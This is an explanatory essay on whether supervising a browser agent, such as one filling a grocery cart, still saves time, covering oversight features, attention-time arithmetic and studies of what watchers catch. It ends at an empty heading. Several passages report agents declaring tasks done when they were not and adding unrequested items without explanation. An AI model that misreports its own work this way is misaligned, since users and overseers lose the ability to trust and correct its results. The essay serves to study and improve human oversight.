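# Watching a browser agent versus saving time by delegating to it

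## What a browser agent does and what its user can supervise

A browser agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on websites by reading pages, clicking, typing and scrolling. The user describes an outcome in ordinary language, and the agent works through the site's own pages to reach it, so the shop or airline does not have to provide a special connection for software. *Introducing Operator* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of an early browser agent, includes ordering groceries among its examples. This example is useful because almost everyone knows that the job involves finding each item on a list, choosing between brands and sizes, getting the quantities right and paying.

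### One run, from instruction to report

A run is one execution of a delegated task. Suppose a user writes: "Fill a pick-up cart at my usual supermarket with everything on this list, choose brands I have bought before, and stop before paying." The AI model behind the agent cannot click anything by itself. A separate program controls the browser, and the program and the model exchange messages in a loop, which Google's *Computer use*, a guide for developers, sets out roughly as follows:

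1. The program sends the model the user's instruction and a screenshot of the current page.
2. The model returns an action, such as a click at a particular point on the screen or some text to type. Google's recent models add a short statement of intent, for example that the click is meant to open the search box.
3. The program performs the action in the browser.
4. The program takes a new screenshot and sends it back to the model.

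The loop repeats from the second point until the task is complete or something else stops it. In each pass, called a step, the agent observes the page, chooses an action and performs it.

If the list includes taco shells, the agent might click the search box in one step and type the words in the next. The new screenshot shows a page of results, and the agent has to choose a brand and size because the list didn't specify them. It clicks the button beside one product, and the next screenshot shows that the cart counter has gone up by one. If the site instead offers a substitute for an out-of-stock item, the offer appears in the screenshot and the agent has to respond to it in its next action. The agent doesn't follow a fixed script for where to click, so the same instruction can lead to different actions on different days.

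Agents differ in what they observe. Anthropic's browser extension, Claude in Chrome, reads the text of web pages and takes screenshots. *Morae* (2025), a study of agents for blind and low-vision people, builds on an open-source agent that uses the page's underlying code. The agent keeps the buttons, text fields and other interactive elements and gives each one an ID.

Steps also vary in size. According to OpenAI's developer guide, a model can return several actions at once or write a short program, which can include loops, to operate the page. OpenAI recommends writing a program for its GPT-6 Astra model. An agent that works this way could add five items to the cart between screenshots, so someone watching for a single click would see several changes in quick succession.

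Long tasks take a browser agent about 30 steps and 10 to 30 minutes, according to *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025). Filling a grocery cart can take less time. A writer for Fast Company Middle East gave Perplexity's Comet browser a link to a shopping list and asked for a pick-up order at the supermarket chain Kroger. Within a few minutes, Comet had put the correct items in the cart and opened the check-out page.

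The run ends with a final report, such as "all 23 items are in your cart". The same model that chose the actions writes this report, which can be wrong. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, the help page for an agent in Chrome, warns that the agent may put the wrong quantity in a cart, forget an item, or confirm that a task is done when it is not. OpenAI advises developers to check the actual outcome and not to rely only on the model's final answer.

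Results are uneven. In *ChatGPT peut faire les courses à votre place*, Grumiaux (2026) had ChatGPT fill a supermarket cart and found no errors. Two days earlier, *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026) had reported a Visa test in which shopping agents failed nearly half the time. *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) describes an investor who received four cartons of 18 eggs, though eggs weren't on his list. When he asked the agent why, it could find no note explaining the choice. It also wrote that the eggs were in "the cart you checked out", which suggests that the investor had the cart in front of him before the order went through.

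### Where a person can step in

The user of a grocery agent has several chances to notice that sort of thing, including before the agent's first click and after its last. Liang, Barik and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents*, reviewed eleven agents and interviewed practitioners to map the choices designers face. Much of their map covers what the user can see of a run and how the user can intervene.

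Some agents begin by showing a plan. In Chrome, the user reads the plan and clicks "Start Task" only if it looks right. Google suggests checking that Gemini, the AI model in the browser, has understood the request and the user's personal details. If the plan names the wrong branch of the supermarket, or home delivery instead of pick-up, the user can correct it in a few seconds. A plan rarely settles details that depend on pages the agent has not opened yet, such as which taco shells are in stock. Plans can also change partway through, and Liang and colleagues treat the user's role in re-planning as a separate design question.

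While the agent works, the user can watch its browser in a live view. Chrome runs the task in a tab with a glow around it, 9to5Google (2026) reported, and the user can switch to that tab or keep visiting other sites. A live view shows the page itself, so an attentive shopper could see the agent pick a crate of twelve tins instead of the two on the list, but it helps only while someone is watching. Google's help page nonetheless calls monitoring "the most important way to protect against risk" and says Chrome's safeguards do not replace it.

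The trace is the record of a run's steps, and unlike the live view it stays available afterward. It may contain descriptions of actions, the model's written reasoning, screenshots, or a mixture of these. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes a fairly full version in Magentic-UI, a research interface for browser agents. Magentic-UI describes every action under the relevant plan step, lets the user collapse a group of actions into a summary, and saves the live view as a series of screenshots. Records in commercial products are less uniform. Among the nine systems that Zhou and colleagues tried, some presented each step as a clickable entry with its screenshot, some put the activity log inside the screenshots with a slider to move through them, and some offered only a playback of screenshots with no log. With only a playback, a shopper who wants to know where the eggs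 came from has to search the screenshots for them.

In a confirmation, the agent pauses and asks the user to approve an action or check the work so far. Developers can build this into the step cycle. In Google's version, a safety system may label the model's proposed action as allowed, blocked, or in need of the user's approval before the program performs it.

Whether an agent needs approval for an action usually depends on how hard the action would be to undo. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the help page for an agent that works on a remote computer, says the agent will ask for confirmation before actions that could be hard to reverse or that commit the user to something, such as a booking or a payment. By that test, the agent can put milk in a cart without approval, because removing it takes one click, but it needs approval to place the order. OpenAI's *Operator System Card*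 (2025), the safety report on the earlier product, similarly says that searching for shoes does no harm, whereas buying the wrong pair leaves the user with something to put right. Chrome goes further with purchases and leaves the user to click the buy button.

Takeover means that the user takes direct control of the agent's browser during a run. The user may start it after seeing something go wrong, or the agent may ask for it when it gets stuck or reaches a step that the user has to complete personally. In the grocery task, the user might take over to choose a substitute for the missing taco shells, then click a button to hand the browser back. The agent then continues from the page as the user left it. Takeover does not always work. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* reports that the reviewer was asked to take over and sometimes could not because the interface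 had frozen.

Stopping the run altogether is simpler, and most products have a button for it. Liang and colleagues also list two rarer controls. The user can go back to an earlier step and let the agent continue from there, or demonstrate an action for the agent to generalise from.

The user can still review a run after it ends by checking the result and the trace. A grocery order is easy to check because the cart shows each product's quantity and price, which the user can compare with the shopping list. If something does not match, the user can look through the trace to find out why. If the agent stopped before paying, the user can correct a wrong quantity with a click. If the order has already gone through, the user may have to request a refund or keep the extra items.

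### Attention time and elapsed time

Each of these openings takes some of the user's time, but in different ways, so it helps to distinguish attention time from elapsed time. Attention time is the time a person spends on a run, including writing the instruction, reading the plan, watching, answering questions, and checking the cart. Elapsed time is the time between giving the instruction and having a correct result. If a delivery arrives with 72 unwanted eggs, elapsed time continues until the mistake is fixed.

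The grocery task shows how much the two can differ. In each of two imaginary runs with the same list, the user spends two minutes writing the instruction and three minutes checking the cart at the end.

| | Agent at work | What the user does meanwhile | Elapsed time | Attention time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow run | 40 minutes | Something else | 43 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Fast run | 8 minutes | Watches throughout | 11 minutes | 13 minutes |

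The slow run takes almost four times as long as the fast one but needs less than half as much of the user's attention. Attention time can exceed elapsed time, as it does in the fast run, because the user started thinking about the task before handing it over. Pauses can also add much more elapsed time than attention time. If the agent asks for confirmation while the user is in a meeting, the run may stop for half an hour, even though answering may take only ten seconds.

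In 2025 Isa Fulford, the research lead for OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, had it order cupcakes. According to Futurism's *Double Agent*, which quotes an interview in Wired, the order took almost an hour, but Fulford still found it easier than doing the job herself "because I didn’t want to do it". Gizmodo relayed The Verge's impression that the agent could be slow and did not suit someone who wanted to sit and watch it work.

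In a Consumer Reports test of restaurant bookings, the tester found a restaurant app on a phone just as easy to use as the agent in Microsoft's Edge browser, and arguably faster. The agent got stuck for more than two minutes on its first attempt. It succeeded on the second in a little over two minutes, with the tester supplying contact details to finish the booking.

People also delegate to avoid tedium or effort, not only to save time, as Fulford's remark suggests. *Delegating or Doing?* (Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 73 students did sixteen small tasks in a web application, some with a chat assistant and some without. Students told to rely on the assistant made about six clicks per task and took 47 seconds, while those without it made about ten and took 48 seconds. The assistant called the application's functions directly instead of clicking through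 pages as a browser agent does, so the figures may not carry over to browser agents. They still show that a tool can reduce effort while saving almost no time.

Others delegate because a website is hard for them to use. *Morae* cites earlier research in which agents made computer tasks simpler for blind and low-vision people than traditional screen readers, which read pages aloud, did. A shopper who would otherwise have to navigate a crowded supermarket site by ear may still find an agent useful even if it needs constant supervision.

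For most users, though, having to supervise an agent conflicts with their reason for delegating, which is to be free of the work. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed twelve daily users of AI agents, who felt that staying wasted their time and that switching away scattered their attention. A participant in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, complained that following an agent too closely had made them "more of a maintainer of AI" than someone who benefits from it.

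## Working out whether a watched run still saves time

Some people would rather not delegate a task if they have to watch the agent do it. In a study by Zhou and colleagues, eight people tried agents on five tasks, including filling a cart with pizza ingredients. One participant said, "If I have to check every step my agent is making ..." Six of the eight said they were still unsure when to look, even though they could take control of the browser.

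A browser agent can make a mistake at any step, so a user who wants to catch mistakes as they happen has to watch the whole run. This adds to the time spent writing the instruction. If the agent is slower than a person, delegating the job makes it take longer.

Reviewers of OpenAI's Operator made the same complaint in January 2025. Keegan (2025), in *OpenAI’s “Operator” is here to slowly take over your computer*, expected users to spend more time babysitting the agent than doing the task themselves would take. In OpenAI's own demonstrations, Operator took 152 steps on a grammar quiz and 146 to work out the refund on a cancelled order. Futurism likened the experience to supervising a grandparent on Facebook, and reported a subscriber's complaint that Operator was too slow and didn't ask for help when it clearly needed it. Neither article timed the same task both with Operator and by hand.

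### The attention-time formula

For one delegated run:

Attention time = instructing + (share of the run watched × run length) + reviewing + (chance of failure × repair time)

Repair time is the time the user spends fixing a failed run, either by correcting the agent or by finishing the task themselves. Multiplying it by the chance of failure gives the average repair time per run. Delegation saves the user time only if the total time they spend on a run, including this average, is less than they would need to do the task by hand.

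The grocery order can serve as an example again, with assumed numbers. The user could fill the cart by hand in 15 minutes. Writing the instruction takes 2 minutes and checking the finished cart takes 3. The agent works for 20 minutes. Three runs in ten go wrong and take 10 minutes each to repair, an average of 3 minutes per run.

| Minutes of attention | Instructing | Watching | Reviewing | Average repair | Total | Against 15 minutes by hand |
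|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watched throughout | 2 | 20 | 3 | 3 | 28 | 13 lost |
| Glanced at for a tenth of the run | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 10 | 5 saved |
| Left alone | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 7 saved |

Everything except watching takes 8 minutes, so delegating saves time only if the user watches for less than 7 minutes. The break-even share is therefore 35% of a 20-minute run.

The table probably slightly overstates the time an attentive user would need, since they would catch some mistakes early and review the cart faster. But even if watching made both review and repair unnecessary, the total would still be 22 minutes, and the run alone takes longer than shopping by hand. For full watching to break even on the original numbers, the agent would have to finish in 7 minutes.

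The assumed failure rate is close to the best result in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested six browser agents on 519 tasks, using copies of websites that they controlled. On the unmodified sites, the best agent failed about 28% of the tasks and the worst about 67%. When the researchers introduced problems that occur on real sites, such as server errors or a "Saved" message for a change that the site had not saved, failure rates rose to between 56% and 85%. Newer models have since replaced all six, so current agents may well do better.

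At the worst agent's rate of 67%, average repair in the grocery example would rise from 3 minutes to 6.7, and the user could watch only about a sixth of the run without losing time overall. At 85%, that share falls to 7.5%. The user therefore has less time to watch a less reliable agent, despite having more reason to.

Skipping the review would save some minutes, but it's risky, because in three quarters of the failures on the disturbed sites, the agent had declared the run finished although a required change was missing. Even if nobody watches the run, reviewing it can take up all the time that delegating saved. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* cites earlier research in which people either put less effort into verifying or spent longer verifying than they would have spent doing the task themselves.

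### How much of a run is waiting

Zhou and colleagues later measured where the time goes. They had 48 people supervise simulated agents that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game, and the participants had to find and fix the agents' mistakes. The main purpose was to test a model of when an agent should pause for confirmation, but the researchers also split the average task of 246.78 seconds into its parts:

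- The agent's work, including steps it had to redo, took 195.55 seconds.
- Confirming whether the work so far was right took 32.08 seconds.
- Diagnosing an error, which means finding the step where it happened, took 21.85 seconds.

(As printed, the parts add up to slightly more than the total.)

Confirming and diagnosing together took about 54 seconds. A user who checked the work and looked away the rest of the time would therefore spend less than a quarter as much time watching as one who watched the whole run. The exact ratio depends on the simulated agent's speed, which the researchers fixed at 20 seconds per shopping step and 10 seconds per step in the other two tasks. With a faster agent, watching the whole run would have taken less time.

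The study had no condition in which people did the tasks by hand, so it can't show whether delegating saved time. As a rough estimate, if a person could do such a task by hand in less than 54 seconds, delegating would lose time even without any watching. If the task took more than about 250 seconds by hand, delegating would save attention even for a user who watched throughout. Between those figures, it depends on how much the user watches. For a task that takes two minutes by hand, the user could watch about a third of the agent's work and break even. These estimates leave out the time spent writing the instruction, which would make delegating look somewhat worse.

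### What watching might be worth anyway

Few people need to watch a whole run. In the grocery example, a user who checks the run for 2 of the 20 minutes keeps most of the time saved. But each check takes more time than the seconds spent looking, because the user has to leave another activity and then get back into it. Of the twelve people whom Pu and colleagues interviewed, eleven switched to other work while they waited and seven turned to their phones or social media. Several spent longer on the other activity than they had intended.

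Suppose the two minutes of watching consist of eight 15-second looks, and the user needs another minute to regain concentration after each one. The total then rises from 10 minutes to 18, which is longer than shopping by hand would take. With two one-minute looks, it would rise only to 12. A few well-timed looks therefore save much more time than frequent checking, but the user still has to guess which moments matter. Watching the whole run doesn't remove the guesswork either. Ten of the twelve participants said they often watched to catch errors, and one of them had stopped an agent that was searching the wrong folder. But they mostly found the trace illegible, and one participant regularly missed the end of a run despite watching for it.

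Watching can also teach the user where an agent goes wrong. One participant in Zhou and colleagues' experiment compared the agent to a new employee, whose intermediate work a manager checks until several tasks have gone well. On the grocery numbers, three fully watched runs take 39 minutes longer than shopping by hand, and six unwatched runs then make up that time. Someone who orders every week would be ahead after nine weeks, but someone who delegates the planning of one holiday would have no later runs in which to make up the time.

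A few good runs are weaker evidence than they seem, though. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) applies a standard statistical rule to how many flawless results a user needs before trusting an AI system without checks. By that rule, after ten flawless runs in a row, the user can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 26%. To be equally confident that it is below 10%, the user would need 29. Websites also change after the user has stopped watching. When Yin and colleagues modified their sites, the agents failed on average 49% of the tasks they had completed on the unmodified versions.

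The formula also assumes that the user could do the task by hand. For a shopper who would need an hour with a screen reader, even the fully watched run saves 32 minutes. The benefit is less clear when the user doesn't understand the task or the software, because that also makes the agent's work hard to judge. One of Pu and colleagues' participants, who had no technical background, couldn't evaluate what the agent was doing and said, "I basically trust it."

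Such a user might do better getting help with the task than delegating it. *Beyond Chat and Clicks* (2026) tested DOMSteer, an assistant that changes a complicated page to guide the person using it. People using DOMSteer took about three minutes per task, a minute less than people using a chat assistant. An autonomous agent was faster than both groups but significantly less accurate than the DOMSteer users.

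Perhaps the best reason to watch is that the harm from some mistakes goes far beyond the time needed to repair them. Lijo suggests dividing the time a tool saves by the number of extra errors it lets through. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three more errors per hundred tasks, it saves time overall only when the average error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with.

The same division works for watching. Leaving the grocery agent alone saves 20 minutes a run compared with watching it. If watching would catch one otherwise unnoticed error in every 20 runs, leaving the agent alone is better unless such an error sets the user back more than 400 minutes. The wrong taco shells wouldn't, but a non-refundable flight on the wrong date might, if the user converts the lost money into hours. One catch in 20 runs is a generous assumption, since people overlook many of the mistakes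 that happen in front of them. A user who is worried about one expensive click can also check that click without watching the other 19 minutes.

Faster agents weaken the original objection more directly. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared agents with people on tasks from various occupations and found that, where both succeeded, the agents took 88.3% less time. Supermarket sites may not allow that speed, but if they did, the 15-minute order would take the agent less than 2 minutes. A user who watched the whole run would then spend just under 10 minutes in total and save about 5. The other 8 minutes, for instructing, reviewing and repairing, would stay the same however fast the agent became.

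### Time saved once checking counts

*GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on professional work such as reports and spreadsheets, found that those remaining minutes can cancel out most of a large speed-up. Its appendix uses a formula with nearly the same parts as the one above: the model's working time, plus the time an expert takes to review the result, plus the chance of failure multiplied by the time to redo the work.

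The average task took an expert 404 minutes by hand. GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes, roughly 90 times as fast. But reviewing its work took 109 minutes, and 61% of its results did not beat the human expert's version. If the expert redoes those from scratch, the average total is about 360 minutes, which is only 1.12 times as fast as working by hand. Letting the model try repeatedly before the expert steps in raises that to 1.39 times. With the older GPT-4o, the expert would have worked at 0.87 times the speed of working without AI.

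The calculation harshly treats every result that didn't beat the expert's as worthless, although other experts most often rated GPT-5's losing results as acceptable but weaker. Lijo reworked the figures without that assumption and put the possible speed-up from a single attempt between 1.12-fold and 3.56-fold. Even an instant, perfect model couldn't speed up the work more than about 3.7-fold while the expert spends 109 minutes reviewing each result. Similarly, if instructing the agent takes 2 minutes and reviewing the grocery order takes 3, even an instant, flawless one could only cut 15 minutes of attention to 5.

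*GDPval* leaves out the harm from catastrophic mistakes, and other measurements can also make a careless user look efficient. Lijo re-examines an experiment in which management consultants worked on a problem chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants with the model and some training in using it took 26.2 minutes on average, compared with 37.7 for those without it. But the consultants using the model got the right answer only 60% of the time, compared with 84.5% for the others. Lijo calculates that the AI saved time overall only if someone could catch and undo a wrong answer in less than about 47 minutes.

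More recent figures come from programming experiments by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in which developers recorded how long whole tasks took with and without AI. In the first experiment, experienced developers took 19% longer with the AI tools of early 2025. In the second, which began in August 2025, returning developers took 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, but both ranges of uncertainty include no effect. METR thinks the true saving was probably larger, because 30% to 50% of developers said they had kept some tasks out of the experiment rather than do them without AI.

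Later estimates are higher and rest on more assumptions. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If the code was of equal quality, then by Kwa's models coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the analysis.

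For browser agent users, these figures are mainly a warning against treating the agent's speed as the time saved. Unlike a programmer, who can run automatic tests on an agent's work, a shopper has to read the cart, though that is much quicker than reading most code.

### Several agents at once

METR also found that some developers couldn't say how long a task had taken them, because they had worked on something else while the agent was busy. A user can run more agents during that time, and then the useful question is how many runs one person can keep going at once.

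Robotics researchers worked on this problem long before browser agents existed. In 2003 Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, defined neglect time as the time a robot can go without its user's attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is the time the user has to spend on the robot between those periods. (The 2003 paper calls it interaction effort.) Together they give the fan-out, the number of robots that one person can operate at once:

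Fan-out = (interaction time + neglect time) ÷ interaction time

A browser agent that needs 2 minutes of instruction and then works alone for 20 would have a fan-out of 22 ÷ 2, or 11, if the user didn't also have to deal with the result. Adding 3 minutes of review and an average of 3 minutes of repair brings interaction time to 8 minutes and lowers the fan-out to 28 ÷ 8, or 3.5. If the user watches every run from start to finish, neglect time is zero and the fan-out is 1. *Fan-out*, a 2004 paper by Olsen and Wood, makes the same distinction with a user who doesn't trust a robot's odometer and watches the robot, and so can't do anything else while it is active.

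Olsen and Wood tested the idea with simulated robots that searched a maze. People kept about 1.5 robots active on average when the robots stopped at every obstacle, and about 5 when the robots could plan a way around. Tripling the speed of the simplest robots cut the fan-out from 2.5 to 0.9, because they reached the next obstacle sooner and then stood waiting. A faster browser agent shortens a single watched run, but if it stops with a question every few steps, its questions likewise come more often.

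In practice, people manage fewer robots than the formula predicts. Olsen and Wood point out that interaction time tends to grow with the number of robots, since the user has to work out which one needs attention and remember what it was doing. Participants in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* ran three browser tasks at once and had similar trouble. Eight of the twelve wanted to leave the agent running and come back to review its work, but one said it was hard to go back after missing a point.

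The time saved also depends on how much the user trusts the agent. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the time a robot can operate alone from the time its user thinks it can. The larger the gap, the further the actual fan-out falls below its potential. If an agent could safely work alone for 20 minutes but its user checks it every 5, the extra capacity is wasted.

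Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* reports that 84% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, run no more than two sessions at a time. Some evidence suggests that people who run more save more time. METR (2026) analysed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its staff and estimated that they completed tasks between 1.5 and 13 times as fast as an engineer without AI. The person with the largest estimated speedup averaged at least 2.3 main agents running at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52.

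METR treats these factors as soft upper limits, partly because staff sometimes used the agent for low-value work they would otherwise have skipped. The method also counted people as working only during ten-minute windows in which they typed a message. Half an hour of silently reading an agent's output would hardly have counted, so the figures may miss some of the time spent checking.

Checking ultimately limits how many runs one person can handle, because each run produces a result to review. In the grocery example, each run takes 8 minutes of attention even when nobody watches it. One person can therefore complete at most seven and a half orders an hour, however many agents are running, compared with four by hand. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes the same point about software, where a company's capacity for review doesn't grow when its agents produce more code.

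To get past the limit, the user has to accept some results without looking at them. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) proposes that organisations first have experts judge the AI's output on a set of pilot tasks, then use those judgments to set a rule for which later results can go out without review. This takes expert time at the start, so it suits a company with thousands of similar tasks better than a household with one grocery order a week.

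## What people catch and miss while an agent works

The time calculation counts watching as time lost. Whether watching is worthwhile depends on how many mistakes the watcher prevents, and studies differ widely on this. In one test, a person nearly doubled an agent's success rate. In another, people missed most of the hidden mistakes and were usually confident they hadn't.

### Success rates with and without a person

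Ou, Huq and colleagues (2025) report the most encouraging result in *CowPilot*. Their browser extension shows the user each action the agent is about to take, with its reasoning, and the agent goes ahead unless the user objects within five seconds. The user can reject the action, do a few steps by hand, and then let the agent resume.

Three of the researchers tried the extension on 27 tasks from WebArena, a set of test websites that includes a shop and a forum. They compared two AI models, GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 8B.

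| | Tasks completed | Agent's steps per task | Person's steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 48% | 5.5 | 0 |
| GPT-4o with a person | 95% | 6.4 | 1.1 |
| Llama 8B alone | 4% | 7.0 | 0 |
| Llama 8B with a person | 81% | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| Person alone | 89% | 0 | 9.9 |

With GPT-4o, the person intervened less than once per task on average, usually because the agent kept repeating an action that didn't work or did something obviously wrong, such as opening the "Customers" tab to look for an order. Conditions were close to ideal for a watcher because the mistakes were easy to see, the agent failed about half the tasks when left alone, and the people watching had helped design the system. The advantage over working by hand was also small (95% against 89%, or fewer than two tasks out of 27).

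With Llama, the person took almost half the steps and still completed fewer tasks than someone working without an agent. The researchers counted steps rather than minutes, so it isn't clear whether supervising either model saved time.

WebBench is a much larger test, with more than 5,000 tasks on about 450 real websites. *The Current State of Browser Agents* (Wu and Marshall, 2025), a talk by two of the people behind WebBench, compared several unsupervised agents with OpenAI's Operator under human supervision. On tasks that only involved finding information, the best unsupervised agent and supervised Operator both completed about 80%. On tasks that changed something on the site, such as submitting a form, the unsupervised agents' success fell by 50% or more, while supervised Operator's fell by only about 10%.

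Supervision may not explain the whole difference, because the unsupervised agents were different products. A person can also get an agent past obstacles without catching any mistakes. Skyvern, which helped create the test and sells its own agent, reports in *Web Bench* that the harder tasks included logging in and entering two-factor codes. Some agents also failed because they couldn't solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that a site uses to keep out bots. An agent can ask a person to take over for steps like these, so nobody has to watch the rest of the run.

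Newer agents have since outperformed the supervised Operator, which completed 76.5% of WebBench tasks. By August 2025, an unsupervised agent from the company rtrvr.ai had completed more, according to *rtrvr.ai Achieves 81.39% on Halluminate Web Bench* (2025), though it still failed about a third of the tasks that changed a site. On WebArena, the top score in May 2026 was 75.7%, compared with 58.1% for Operator, according to Wizwand's table of published results, *Web Task Automation on WebArena All tasks*.

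The better an agent is, the less often a watcher will see it fail. Suppose every run takes 20 minutes, as in the grocery example. At GPT-4o's failure rate of 52% in the *CowPilot* test, someone watching every run would see one failed run per 38 minutes on average. At the 24% failure rate of the best WebArena agent, it would be one per 82 minutes. Catching a failure would take longer still if the watcher didn't recognise every one.

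Help can also make a difference when nobody is watching. *Magentic-UI* (2025), the paper that introduced the research interface of that name, describes a test on 162 questions that required research. A second AI model played the user. It commented on the agent's plan, answered when the agent asked for help, and supplied an answer if the agent finished without one. The agent's success rate rose from 30.3% to 51.9%, although it asked for help in only 10% of the tasks.

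However, this simulated user had notes on how a person had solved each question, and it supplied the final answer in 18% of the tasks. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from the notes. When a more capable model played the user without notes, the success rate was 42.6%.

### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

Some websites use dark patterns, which are designs meant to lead people into mistakes. A shop may add an item the customer didn't choose to the cart, or tick a box in advance that lets it share the customer's data. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how well people avoided 16 dark patterns, both when working alone and when supervising an agent.

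The researchers built imitation shopping, social media and video sites, each with one manipulative design. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised Operator on eight others. To avoid long waits, participants watched recordings of Operator at work, with its plan in text beside the browser. They could pause a recording, let it continue to show approval, or skip it if they disagreed with the agent's actions. The researchers didn't tell them the study was about manipulation.

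People avoided the designs more often when supervising (about 85% on average across the 16 tasks) than when working alone (about 72%). The paper's text reports an improvement in 14 tasks, but its table shows improvement in only ten. In four others, everyone avoided the design in both conditions, and in the remaining two the supervisors did worse. About 11 people did each task in each condition, so one person could shift a rate by about nine percentage points.

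The comparison was with people working alone, not with an unwatched Operator, so the study can't show how much of the improvement came from watching. In an earlier phase, Operator by itself had avoided 11 of the designs and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Supervisors avoided those 11 designs at least 90% of the time, and Operator may deserve much of the credit. They had far more trouble with the five that Operator had asked about:

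| Design | Avoided by people alone | Avoided by supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful option selected in advance | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 46% | 82% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40% | 25% |
| Important information disguised | 20% | 33% |

Supervisors did better on four of the five, but they still fell for these designs almost half the time. Having an agent stop and ask therefore isn't enough if the user doesn't recognise what is wrong with the page. For instance, many participants thought it was normal for a site to require an account, so they saw no reason to object to registering.

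Supervisors often avoided a design without recognising it. They ended the task because Operator had done something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. Participants could skip a task without consequence, but a real user would still have to get it done.

Supervision also had three drawbacks. One was that people paid less attention to the rest of the page. They reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% of those they did alone. Several looked only at the product Operator had selected. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Another accepted Operator's choice of bin bags and realised only on returning to the site that they might be too small. Someone watching the grocery run could confirm that the agent had added taco shells without noticing the cheaper packet beside them.

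Supervising was also mentally demanding. Eight participants described switching between the written plan and the browser, and often missing actions because the screen changed quickly. Thirteen had to guess why Operator had made a choice, which took effort they could have spent examining the website.

The third drawback was a weaker sense of control. Participants were happy for the agent to look things up or fill in their details, but resented it picking one of several suitable products without asking. One wanted to choose from the top three options. Watching the agent doesn't give users that control, because it has usually made its choice by the time they see it.

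### Why attention wanders

Industry had similar problems when it automated its control rooms. Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating a process can add to the difficulties with its human operators, who remain responsible when something abnormal happens. Bainbridge also concluded from vigilance studies by Mackworth (1950) that even a highly motivated person can't effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it (quoted in a 2020 blog post, also called *Ironies of automation*).

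The half-hour limit matters little for a single grocery order, because the run usually ends sooner and the page changes every few seconds. Tang and colleagues' participants had the opposite problem, with too much happening for them to follow. The limit matters more for someone who watches one run after another, especially if the agent is so reliable that hours pass without a mistake.

Complacency is a more immediate problem in short runs. Parasuraman and Manzey's review of earlier studies, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that people become complacent about automation when manual tasks compete for their attention. Anyone who starts a browser agent and then turns to their email is in that position within seconds.

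Switching to something else doesn't free a person's attention either. Pu and colleagues' interviewees couldn't tell how long they could leave an agent alone, because it might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour", stall, or need an answer. In the experiment that followed, six of 16 participants described having to interrupt what they had switched to and go back to the agent. One of them said, "you're constantly checking — your vigilance is everywhere."

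### A side chat for short waits

The same experiment tested a way to keep people engaged. Pu and colleagues built Sidecar, a second chat that sits beside the main agent in the same browser tab. It can read the main agent's conversation and unfinished work but can't change either. It lists decisions the agent has made that the user never specified, and suggests ideas to explore. The user can ask it questions or draft the next instruction while the main agent continues.

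Each participant spent about 15 minutes on a task with Sidecar and another 15 on a similar task without it. Half built small web applications and half generated video clips. Neither activity involved an agent operating websites, so the results may not carry over to browser agents.

The participants waited 119 times, for a median of 76 seconds without Sidecar and 72 seconds with it. They spent 35% of the waiting time in other browser tabs without Sidecar and 13% with it. They left the agent's tab during 26 of 56 waits without Sidecar, compared with 7 of 63 with it. Their median rating for fragmented attention also fell, from 6 without Sidecar to 3 with it on a seven-point scale.

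The median rating for mental demand, however, rose from 2.5 to 5. People had to interpret Sidecar's suggestions and relate them to what the main agent was doing. Suggestions about the next step were manageable, but one participant described getting caught in a loop of thinking ahead whenever a new one appeared. Five participants also said novelty had made them more engaged, so the effect might fade.

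Six participants used Sidecar to notice unwanted decisions while the agent was still working. One saw what sort of game the agent was building, realised they wanted a different one and intervened. On the task without Sidecar, the same person had understood what the agent was doing only when the finished interface appeared. The researchers recorded attention, behaviour and opinions but didn't count how many mistakes people caught, so they can't say whether Sidecar led to better results.

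For most browser tasks, a full side chat would probably use up the time that delegating was meant to save. Someone who delegates the grocery order so they can answer email doesn't want to discuss groceries while the agent works. The list of decisions the user left unspecified seems more useful, because a shopper could read "chose the 12-pack of taco shells" or "accepted a substitute for the yogurt" in a few seconds, without searching the trace.

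A list like that would also show users where their instructions were incomplete, as Sidecar did for several participants. One found "places where I had to make decisions that I didn't think about". But the list has to suit its reader. A designer without a coding background had no use for questions about an algorithm she had deliberately left to the agent. She wanted to know where the spacing and font had come from.

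### How people decide how much to check

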